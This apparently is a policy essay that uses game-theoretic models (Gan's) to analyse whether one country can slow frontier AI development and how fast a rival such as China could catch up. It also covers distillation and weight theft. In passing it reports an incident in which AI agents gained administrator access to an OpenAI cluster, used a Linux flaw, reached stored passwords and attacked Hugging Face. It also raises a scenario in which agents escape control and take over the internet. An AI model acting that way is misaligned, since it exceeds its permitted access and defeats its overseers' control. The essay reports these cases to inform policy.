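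Domestic defences help against foreign accidents as well as foreign criminals. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which used AI to sort through security alerts, caught the July intrusion days before OpenAI understood what its agents had done. But a system that nobody could shut down might spread through computers in many countries, and one country's defences might then only delay the damage. Preventing such a disaster depends mainly on the laboratory where it would begin, and therefore on the government of that laboratory's country.

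### How abilities leak abroad

Foreign developers can narrow the lag between closed and open-weight models through their own discoveries or through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes millions of requests to American models since late 2024, many of them sent through "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide where a customer is. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

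China denies the accusation. An embassy spokesman called it a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", as Shepard (2026) reports in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. The main accusation is more believable, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both described such campaigns on their own networks, though both compete with the companies they accuse.

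Distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. But it happens through the developer's service, so domestic rules can make it harder. The agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. These measures would probably slow distillation but not end it, because a determined company can spread its requests over many accounts and providers.

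Stealing a model's weights is worse, because the thief gets the complete model at once, can remove its safeguards, and doesn't have to train anything. A national government can regulate the company that holds the weights. California already requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased ones (Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*), but a description is a weak requirement. During the July incident, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and reached passwords stored in the cloud. A foreign intelligence service with similar tools might get as far. A government that wants to keep dangerous abilities from spreading abroad should probably set security standards for weights and have its own experts test companies' defenses by attacking them.

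### Using the time before an ability spreads

If a dangerous ability appears first in a domestic closed model, the country has some months to prepare before the ability is freely available. The developer or a government tester has to notice the ability. Defenders then need early access to the model to find software flaws before attackers do. Software makers have to write fixes, and the organisations that use the software have to install them.

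Britain has begun to do some of this. In a pilot, its Project DROMOS used frontier AI to search government code and found hundreds of potential flaws, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The government has also announced £60 million for the first phase of a national automated cyber defence system and £70 million for a centre to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure (ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*). Fixing widely used software also protects users abroad.

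Someone who has learned from an AI model how to make a biological weapon still needs the materials. Companies that synthesise DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is, and a government can make both checks compulsory for domestic sellers and for imports. But an attacker could order DNA from a company in another country and make the pathogen there. The sequence check can also miss a pathogen whose DNA doesn't resemble any known pathogen's.

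An example shows how much depends on timing. Suppose a closed model learns to find serious flaws in the control software of 10,000 industrial sites, and an open-weight model can do the same 26 weeks later, roughly the lag Epoch AI estimated. Testers need four weeks to notice the ability, and defenders and software makers need another six to find the flaws and write fixes. That leaves 16 weeks for installation. If half the remaining sites install the fixes every four weeks, the number still exposed halves four times, from 10,000 to 625. The other rows change one assumption at a time. All the numbers except the lag are invented.

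| Case | Weeks until the ability spreads | Weeks left for installation | Sites still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 26 | 16 | 625 |
| Distillation shortens the lag | 14 | 4 | 5,000 |
| Half of the remaining sites install the fixes every 16 weeks, not every four | 26 | 16 | 5,000 |
| A thief takes the weights in week two | 2 | 0 | 10,000 |

Hundreds of targets remain even in the base case. Getting below 100 would take about 37 weeks in total, so the country would need to keep the ability from spreading for another 11 weeks or speed up installation. The second option may be easier, since it depends on domestic organisations.

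The example is optimistic, partly because it assumes that organisations will use the time. Many of the weaknesses that attackers exploited this autumn had been there for years. Some equipment is also hard to fix. The NCSC's annual report describes sectors, such as energy, with old systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet (ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*). Even OpenAI had not fixed a publicly known flaw in the Linux operating system on one of its machines, and in July its agents used that flaw to take control of the machine.

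Patching also stops only some kinds of attack. Attackers exploited software vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Verizon figures in Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. The rest began in other ways, such as with stolen passwords. And AI models keep gaining new abilities. If a model gains a dangerous one every three months and each takes nine months to defend against, defenders will be working on three at once.

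Defenders also have no time to prepare when the danger comes from the leading model itself. Hugging Face faced an unreleased research model that its staff could not have used for defence. The delay before an ability spreads gives defenders an advantage over criminals with older models, but not over a frontier system that escapes from its developer.

The table compares the risks using the three tests of a national rule, for a country that is home to leading developers. A country without any can still protect its own infrastructure, but it depends on foreign companies for early access to their models.

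| Danger | Changes developers' conduct? | Lowers risk at home? | Lowers risk worldwide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident at a domestic developer | Yes, if the rule covers testing and internal use | Yes | Yes, but only the part that comes from domestic developers |
| Misuse of a hosted domestic model | Yes | Yes, until open-weight models catch up | Yes, for about as long |
| Misuse of a foreign open-weight model | No | Partly, through patching, DNA screening and stronger infrastructure | A little, where fixes reach users abroad |
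| Loss of control at a foreign developer | No | A little, through detection and stronger infrastructure | Hardly at all |
| Distillation of a domestic model | Yes, through customer checks and monitoring | Gains some time | Gains some time |
| Theft of a domestic model's weights | Yes, through security standards | Yes, unless one theft succeeds | Yes, unless one theft succeeds |

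## How far can one country slow its developers before a rival catches up?

No country limits the pace of AI development, so the available estimates of what a limit would do come from models. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan compares companies that race with companies that are all bound by the same limit. A companion paper adds a foreign rival. Gan calls the numbers in both papers illustrative, so they are more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for predicting dates or risks.

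### What a common rule gains

The model covers three equally capable labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they spend half their compute on making models more capable and 5% on safety research. The period then lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the three labs as a group, it lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6%.

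This rule is close to a halt, since it allows only 0.06% of compute for capability research. Progress continues because total compute doubles every six months. A milder rule that delays the end by at most a year allows 7.7% of compute for this research and leaves the risk at 47%.

Delay lowers the risk only because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of that research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. But delay also adds risk, because the labs spend longer running systems that are already dangerous. If safety research made little progress in the extra years, most of the benefit would be lost, and if the labs learned nothing from it, slowing down would increase the risk.

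### Why the labs race anyway

All three labs would be better off under the rule, but each has two reasons to hurry. First, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to commercial leadership by 2.5. Second, a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but each lab's own systems account for only a third of the danger, so a lab that slows down alone can reduce only that third, which is the same free-riding problem that countries face.

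Gan adds up the monthly danger over the takeoff period into a total H, which gives a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Let V be the amount by which H falls if all N labs take one month longer. A lab deciding for itself then weighs these quantities:

1. Its own delay lowers H by only V/N.
2. The delay costs it r, the monthly discount on profits that arrive later.
3. The delay also costs it κ(N − 1)π/N in lower odds of winning the prize. Here κ measures how much a head start matters, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

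The lab waits only if V/N is at least as large as the two losses combined, which means V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, V must be at least 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, all the labs wait together and their odds don't change, so another month is worthwhile if V is at least 0.25%. A racing lab therefore refuses delays with V between 0.25% and about 8.3%, even though they would benefit the group.

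If the labs stopped competing but each still ignored the danger to the others, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If they kept competing but each took into account all the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33%. Removing either cause greatly reduces the risk because their effects multiply.

The main weakness of this result is that Gan chose κ to make the labs race at the assumed speed. The model can therefore show how strong commercial rivalry would have to be to produce that speed, but not whether rivalry is why real companies hurry. It also assumes a high risk of catastrophe at full speed. If that risk were 25%, a common rule would cut it to about 4%, and the contest would explain slightly less than half of the gap. If the risk were below about 12%, no value of κ would make the labs race at the assumed speed. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates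 of 5 to 10%, although those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

### One lab's restraint, and the White House Accord

A company that slows down alone achieves roughly a quarter to a third of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three companies.

| Compute for capability research at the restrained lab | At each of the other two labs | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three follow the limit | Share of the full benefit |
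|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The other labs do slow down a little from their usual 50%, since they have less to gain from speed once a competitor has almost dropped out. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't hold in the model, because each would benefit from breaking it. Companies that agree among themselves on a pace may also violate antitrust law. Both problems are reasons to prefer a government rule.

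The White House Accord requires safety controls and audits but lets each company set its own pace, so in the model every lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. The audits could still lead companies to do more safety work. But if they raised every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, the labs would put all the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54%. The same safety effort under a common rule would reduce it to 4%. Gan's model contains no auditors, though, so we can't use it to judge whether the accord's audits would serve their purpose of catching a dangerous model before release.

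In the model, the race would also slow if every lab published its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and the labs would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, but foreign developers would read the findings too.

### How long a leader can stand still

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian quotes Dario Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. A six-month lead therefore seems to allow a six-month delay. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan (2026) argues that a leader may have considerably longer.

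The raw lead is the number of months since the leading country was where its rival is now. Catch-up time is the number of months the rival would need to draw level if the leader stood still. The two differ because the rival makes some of its progress by copying, and a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy. Gan calls this copying "diffusion", the spread of know-how from the leading developers to those behind them.

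Let G be the capability gap, a the speed of the rival's own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. For simplicity, a and δ stay constant. The catch-up time T then follows in four steps:

1. The leader halts when the gap is G₀. From then on the gap shrinks at the rate a + δG.
2. Add a/δ to the gap and call the sum Z. The rate in step 1 equals δZ, so Z shrinks by a constant proportion: after t months it is (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt).
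3. The rival draws level when G is zero, which is when Z has fallen to a/δ. This gives e^(δT) = 1 + δG₀/a. Writing u for δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, we get T = ln(1 + u)/δ.
4. If the rival was keeping pace before the halt, it was moving at a + δG₀, so the raw lead was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing T by the raw lead gives (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u, which depends only on u.

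If the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the ratio in step 4 is 2, so u must be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 80% of the rival's progress at the start, and δ = ln(4.9)/12, or about 13% of the gap a month. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as models improve, the corresponding figure is 10.6%.

Setting the initial gap at 100 points makes the process easier to follow.

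| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Rival's own research, points a month | Diffusion, points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The rival closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest, because by then it has to discover most things for itself. At its initial speed of 16.7 points a month, it would have closed the whole gap in six months, which is the raw lead.

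The calculation assumes that China would need 12 months to catch up, and shows how much of China's progress would have to come from copying for that to be true.

### How slowly a leader can move

A leader that slows down keeps its lead longer than one that stops. If it advances at speed v, the gap G changes by v − a − δG a month and settles at (v − a)/δ. The gap never closes if v is at least a, but if v is lower, the rival eventually overtakes the leader unless the leader reaches the end of the takeoff period first.

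In the worked example, a is about a fifth of both countries' previous speed, so the leader could slow by almost 80% and stay ahead indefinitely, though by a smaller margin. At half speed, the gap settles at 37 points and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to about seven, which leaves less time to deal with a later emergency.

In the full model, a leader that puts less than about 0.85% of its compute into capability research loses the lead before it finishes. The domestic common rule sets this share at 0.06%, so the rival would overtake after about 13.6 months. If the leader keeps its safety research at 5% of compute, the constant share for capability research that best balances global risk against delay is 2.5%. By Gan's formula, this stretches the takeoff period to about 38 months. The worldwide risk is then 57%, compared with 80% if both countries race. The foreign rival therefore takes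 away more than half of the extra time that the common rule would have provided, and much of the added safety.

The leader can fall behind for a while and still win the race. In one of Gan's calculations, the leader pauses for 36 months and the rival passes it, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6, because its stock of chips has grown throughout the pause and the rival, once ahead, has nobody to copy. This would not reassure a government that fears what a rival might do to it with a few months of superiority, such as disabling its weapons or power grid.

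### Pacing rules that can raise the global risk

Several of the rules Gan tests come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. They include minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, a ban on using the newest models to automate AI research, and a monthly limit on the risk a company may take.

The table shows the worldwide risk in Gan's model when the leading country adopts a rule and the rival keeps racing. The two columns of results are based on different assumptions about when the danger ends.

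| Rule in the leading country | Danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes | Each country's danger lasts until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| None; both race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute goes to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% for capability research, 25% for safety | 67% | 67% |
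| 25% for safety, no limit on pace | 57% | 99% |
| Only older models may assist AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |

With no foreign rival, the risk ceiling lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%, and the restriction to older models lowers it to 68%. When a rival is also racing, both rules raise the total risk in the middle column. They let the leader move fast while its models are fairly weak and slow it down once the models are strong, when each month is most dangerous. The rival then has time to reach the same level with unregulated systems, so there are two very dangerous programmes instead of one. The rival's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points in the race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the restriction to older models. Fixed compute shares do better because they spread the delay over the whole period.

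The AI Futures Project prefers the opposite timing. It considers a well-run risk ceiling the best kind of rule because it slows companies late in the takeoff, when haste is most dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety work. That makes sense if no rival is close behind, but the Project concedes that slowing down earlier may be better if rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models. It also suggests relaxing the ceiling if China accelerates, whereas the ceiling in Gan's model stays fixed. The 97% figure is therefore a good argument against a ceiling that ignores the rival, but a weaker one against a ceiling that a regulator can adjust.

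The two 12-month pauses differ only in what the labs do with their compute, but the risk is 29% in one and 71% in the other. This difference matters for the simplest measure the AI Futures Project proposes, which is to make companies spend all their compute on customers for a time. The measure is easy to enforce, but the group offers it only as a stopgap. A government that left it in place for a year would use up most of its lead and gain little safety.

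### Does the danger end when the first country finishes?

The good results in the middle column depend on Gan's stated assumption that when one country completes the takeoff, the other country's systems stop being a threat. The winner might, for example, use its AI to build defences that contain them, but it could prove unable to do this or unwilling to take the risks. If the rival's programme stays dangerous until it too is complete, a 12-month pause leaves a 94% risk instead of 29%.

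The ranking of the rules also depends on whether the first finisher ends the danger. If it does, the year-long pause is the best rule in the table and the very slow 0.85% rule is mediocre. If it doesn't, the 0.85% rule is the best and the pause is only slightly better than an unrestrained race. A leader that advances slowly gives the rival less to copy, so the rival also slows down and has more time for its own safety research. In that case, the rules that backfired no longer do, because a race already carries a 99% risk and hardly any policy could make it worse.

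Even without an agreement, a country can publish its safety research for its rival to learn from, although it can't make the rival's developers use that research. Gan assumes that the rival learns about safety at half the leader's rate, which puts the risk after a 12-month pause at 94%. If the rival learned at the same rate as the leader, the risk would be 62%. If it kept its own slower programme but also adopted half of what the leader learned, the risk would be 47%.

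### Where the numbers come from

The 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk, the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are all the AI Futures Project's own judgments. It put the American lead at four to eight months and thought China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It gave the length and risk of the takeoff "for the sake of example". Gan's results are subject to all the uncertainty in these figures, plus some of their own.

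A slower takeoff makes a pause less valuable. When Gan doubles the takeoff period to 36 months, the best year-long pause leaves a 49% risk instead of 29%, and the leader does better to wait until month 15 to start it.

The gap between raw lead and catch-up time, the result most relevant to policy, depends on how much of the rival's progress comes from diffusion, which nobody has measured. If diffusion accounted for 41% of that progress at the start instead of 81%, the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 7.6. With no diffusion, it would be six months, the same as the raw lead. In Gan's baseline, the rival's own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. That seems low for a country whose companies produced almost a quarter of the notable AI models of 2024, and a higher figure would mean a shorter catch-up time.

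If better security halved the rate of diffusion, the rival would need 14.9 months to catch up, and the longest possible pause would leave an 18% risk instead of 29%, again assuming that whoever finishes first ends the danger. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies' security is too weak to keep out a determined state, so in a race China might get the most advanced models soon after their American developers finish them. It suggests that slowing down while improving security could even give the United States a larger lead when it matters. Slowing the rival's own research depends mostly on chip controls, which come up later.

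### The measured gap between American and Chinese models

People have tried to measure the raw lead. Epoch AI's seven-month average covers the longest period. Estimates for 2026 vary considerably. In May, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine tests, including two whose questions developers had not been able to train on. The same month, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

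In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared to close the gap altogether when it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but it was still far behind the best models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

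Estimates from the autumn differ widely on how far Chinese models trail American ones. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate from October that Chinese models were 3% behind, down from 15% earlier in the year. That estimate rests on a single ranking, LiveBench, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65 on a different index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives these scores and suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, as American companies make distillation harder and Chinese ones lose access to rented chips. Part of the difference between the two estimates comes from new American models released between October and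 late November, and Artificial Analysis had also just changed its tests in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models.

Estimates in months are more useful here than differences in scores, and most fall between four and nine months. The next table shows the catch-up times these estimates imply under the formula from step 4, depending on how much of China's progress comes from diffusion.

| Raw lead | No diffusion | Half from diffusion | 80% from diffusion |
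|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 7 months | 7 | 9.7 | 14 |
| 9 months | 9 | 12.5 | 18 |

The delay a country can impose before a rival catches up could therefore be anywhere from four months to a year and a half. Uncertainty about diffusion contributes about as much to this range as uncertainty about the lead, but researchers have put almost all their effort into measuring the lead.

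Today's lead may also be a poor guide to the lead during takeoff. Public tests compare released models, and developers may have better ones in-house. Gan's takeoff period has not begun, and the AI Futures Project's staff give median estimates between 2027 and 2030 for the milestone that would mark its start. Once it begins, the same lag in months can mean a much larger gap in capability. In Gan's model, a leader at full speed covers the second half of the capability scale in the final three months.

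China could catch up faster if its own research sped up during a pause. Qian thinks the advantages people usually cite would not make much difference within a year. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its developers lack advanced chips to run on it. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, despite the attention given to scientists who return to China. Developers in both countries train their models largely on the same internet. These are reasons to expect the gap to stay fairly stable over a year, though they don't support that expectation over five years.

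Some people want a larger lead before slowing down. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people with this view how large the lead would have to be, and none of them had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, a government can't tell when its lead is large enough to slow down, and it may already have a lead of several months that it isn't using.

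## Is competition with a rival power a good reason not to regulate?

Opponents of AI regulation in Washington often point to China. Set out in full, their argument runs:

1. Regulation slows American developers down.
2. Chinese developers would not slow down in response.
3. Falling behind China is worse than the extra risk that comes from racing.
4. So the United States should not regulate on its own.

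Someone can accept all of this and still think AI is very dangerous, because who has it first matters more as it becomes more powerful.

### Who makes the argument

When a reporter in Ireland asked President Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied, "Whoever wins AI wins." According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he said there could be guardrails but named none, and said that winning would help with the risks. He then called the warnings "a hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart" president, as The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026)).

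David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, so "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). If he is right, even a mild rule could significantly reduce that lead.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic also fears a Chinese lead, but he wants AI development to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that two things changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI has increasingly helped to build its successors, which has sped up progress. And the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could take over the internet within six to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes starting with outside evaluators inside each company, which Anthropic is adopting now, followed by coordination among companies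 in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

The same essay calls a Chinese lead a "grave danger". Amodei expects Chinese projects to run risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If those projects succeeded anyway, he thinks China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He would therefore slow down only as much as the American lead allows, and Qian quotes him as wanting that lead "as large as possible".

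In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he explained that if the two countries are level, both have good reason to keep pushing and nothing stops them. Anthropic made a similar case in 2026 for a "commanding lead" by 2028. This is probably the best version of the argument from rivalry, since it treats a lead as time to be careful. But it supports chip controls and better security much more than deregulation, because a country gets no extra safety from a lead it never uses to slow down.

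People on both sides have money at stake, but that doesn't show whether their premises are true. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have invoked China against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors.

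### Does regulation slow developers down?

Direct measurements of compliance costs are scarce because the laws are new. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety rules on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". It compares this effect with America's advantage of about ten to one in computing power, which by its estimate is worth a lead of one to two years.

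In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri relies partly on evidence from older industries, citing a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, who found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But those industries weren't in a contest where a few months might be decisive, so their experience doesn't fully answer Sacks.

The delay a rule causes matters more here than the money it costs. An audit or an incident report takes up staff time, but the developer can go on training its next model. Even a compulsory version of the federal government's 30-day review would delay only a model's release, and Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to start learning from that model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that if copying saves China about six months, holding every American model back for another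 six months might barely change the balance.

Limits on training slow developers by design. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the leading American labs have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which would give them a 13-month lead if nobody copied. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. By this rough estimate, a rule that halved American compute would shorten the lead by about three months. A ban on using AI to automate AI research could shorten it much more, if Amodei is right that automation is now the main source of speed.

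Security standards for model weights would even help the United States in the race by making the weights harder to steal. The first premise is therefore true of limits on training but mostly false of audits, reporting and security standards.

### Would China keep going?

China regulates AI, though its regulators look mainly at political content. According to the think tank Brookings, China's national programmes focus on using AI in manufacturing, health care and government services, but its military and security agencies have long wanted AI too. Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while American companies are spending hundreds of billions.

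In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither public rhetoric nor investment supported the view that China was racing to build AI with human-level abilities in every field. That evidence is getting old. Alibaba's chief executive has since announced a roadmap to superintelligence, and China could start racing even if it isn't now.

Chinese official statements on controlling AI are mixed. Xi Jinping said in July that AI must always stay under human control, and he supported laws, monitoring and emergency response (SITA's *Trump odmieta medzinárodné regulácie AI. Bojí sa, že ohrozia jeho superinteligenciu* (2026)). But when Amodei published his essay asking Washington to slow AI and tighten chip controls on China, a foreign ministry spokesman complained of fearmongering and confrontation (TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold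 War playbook" (Reuters' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*). Because the essay also asked for chip controls, these reactions are weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a slowdown alone.

Chinese developers' capabilities may be a better guide to how they would respond to an American slowdown. They would have less to copy, and ChinaTalk estimates that without American progress to follow, they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six to seven. So they would probably keep going, but more slowly than the second premise implies.

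### Foreign and domestic rivals

The commentator Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. If Chinese models trail by about seven months, an American company that loses two months falls behind its domestic competitor but stays ahead of every Chinese one. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race" in which less conscientious people would replace anyone who stopped (quoted in Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026).

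Sacks replied to Amodei that a company frightened by its own models can slow down without anyone's permission. That is true, but in Gan's model a lab that slows down on its own achieves only about a quarter to a third of what a common rule would. A national law can impose a common rule on American companies without China's consent. The companies' leaders might not mind. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all backed Amodei's call within days, though they give up little by endorsing it.

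This makes rivalry with China a weaker explanation for why companies hurry. But a government may still care more about China than about which American company comes first.

### How much would the winner win?

The third premise is most plausible if the winner gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first country to build human-level AI would get one. Being slightly ahead may not be enough, and a country that is far behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, the leader may lose control of it, and then no country has the advantage.

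They admit that none of this is conclusive. Rapid self-improvement could also turn a lead of a few months into a huge difference in ability, and a country could do enormous damage without dominating the world.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks in *The Race to What?* (2026) what a lead in AI would be a lead in, since a better model doesn't produce drones without factories, minerals and trained soldiers. He also argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself by warning that AI may escape human control while treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon of the Chinese state. This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because Amodei describes two separate dangers: China might lose control of its AI, or it might keep control and use it. Bauschard's more worrying point, from a 2025 report by FP Analytics, is that a large American lead could provoke China into attacking Taiwan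 or disrupting American AI projects before the lead became permanent.

Abiri argues that giving up regulation doesn't make a country more secure, even if leading in AI is very valuable. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that deregulation brings a lasting lead, faster innovation and a safer country. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that drops its safeguards gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. Unregulated models can also help its enemies with cyberattacks and propaganda, and later with biological weapons.

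The best reply to Abiri is that small differences in scores can hide a lag of several months, and that lag has persisted since Abiri wrote. Rapid copying makes a lead less worth rushing for, but it also gives the leader less time to be cautious. Abiri's case is strongest for protections against misuse, which a country needs whether or not it is ahead.

### Why rivals might race towards a loss

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the first formal model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Competing teams choose how much effort to put into safety, which slows them down. They take less care when losing to a rival would be worse for them, when there are more teams, and when they know more about one another's progress. The last effect may arise because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see how much safety it must give up to win. It suggests that laws that make companies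 publish what their models can do could lead them to take less care.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes the logic further. Two states must decide whether to deploy a very powerful AI system first. Let V be the value of winning, π the chance that the system is safe, D the damage to each state if it isn't, and I the cost of deploying it. If the loser gets nothing, the expected payoffs are:

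- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the state that goes first
- −(1 − π)D for the other state

The damage term is the same in both, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 100, π is 80%, D is 500 and I is 10. The first state expects −30 and the second −100. Both would get zero if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy first than second. The paper calls the range of such cases the "suicide region".

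Distrust increases the advantage of going first. If a state believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 70% chance, going second is worth −150, and the advantage rises from 70 to 120. Amodei gives a similar reason for fearing a Chinese lead, and a Chinese official could say the same about OpenAI.

The paper proposes liability and shared winnings rather than deregulation. Whoever deploys an unsafe system would be liable for the damage, so the damage term would no longer cancel out. A national court could impose this liability on a domestic company, but no court could reliably impose it on a rival state.

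### Why a country might stop anyway

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses to work on safety. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused, but pausing makes a state less likely to win.

Suppose the leading state would win 80% of the time if both states made the same choice. If it pauses while its rival races, it still wins 47% of the time under the lower of the paper's two settings for technological uncertainty, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 8%.

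The table shows how bad a catastrophe must be before pausing is in a state's own interest. The values were calculated from the paper's formulas for a winner-takes-all race at the same setting. A value of 2 means the catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

| State's chance of winning if both choose alike | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 2.9 |
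| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 14.8 |

Suppose both governments put the figure at 5. If they are evenly matched, each will pause only if it expects the other to, so they need trust or an agreement. If one has an 80% chance of winning, it does better to pause whatever its rival does. Once it pauses, the rival does better to pause too, so no agreement is needed.

The two models give different results because they differ on whether a state that holds back can change the chance of catastrophe. In *Strategic Preemption*, the rival deploys a system that is just as likely to fail, so waiting affects only who wins. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the cautious state may still win, and the world then gets the safer system. If a state that paused were certain to lose, the harm from catastrophe would cancel out of their model too, and racing would be the better choice.

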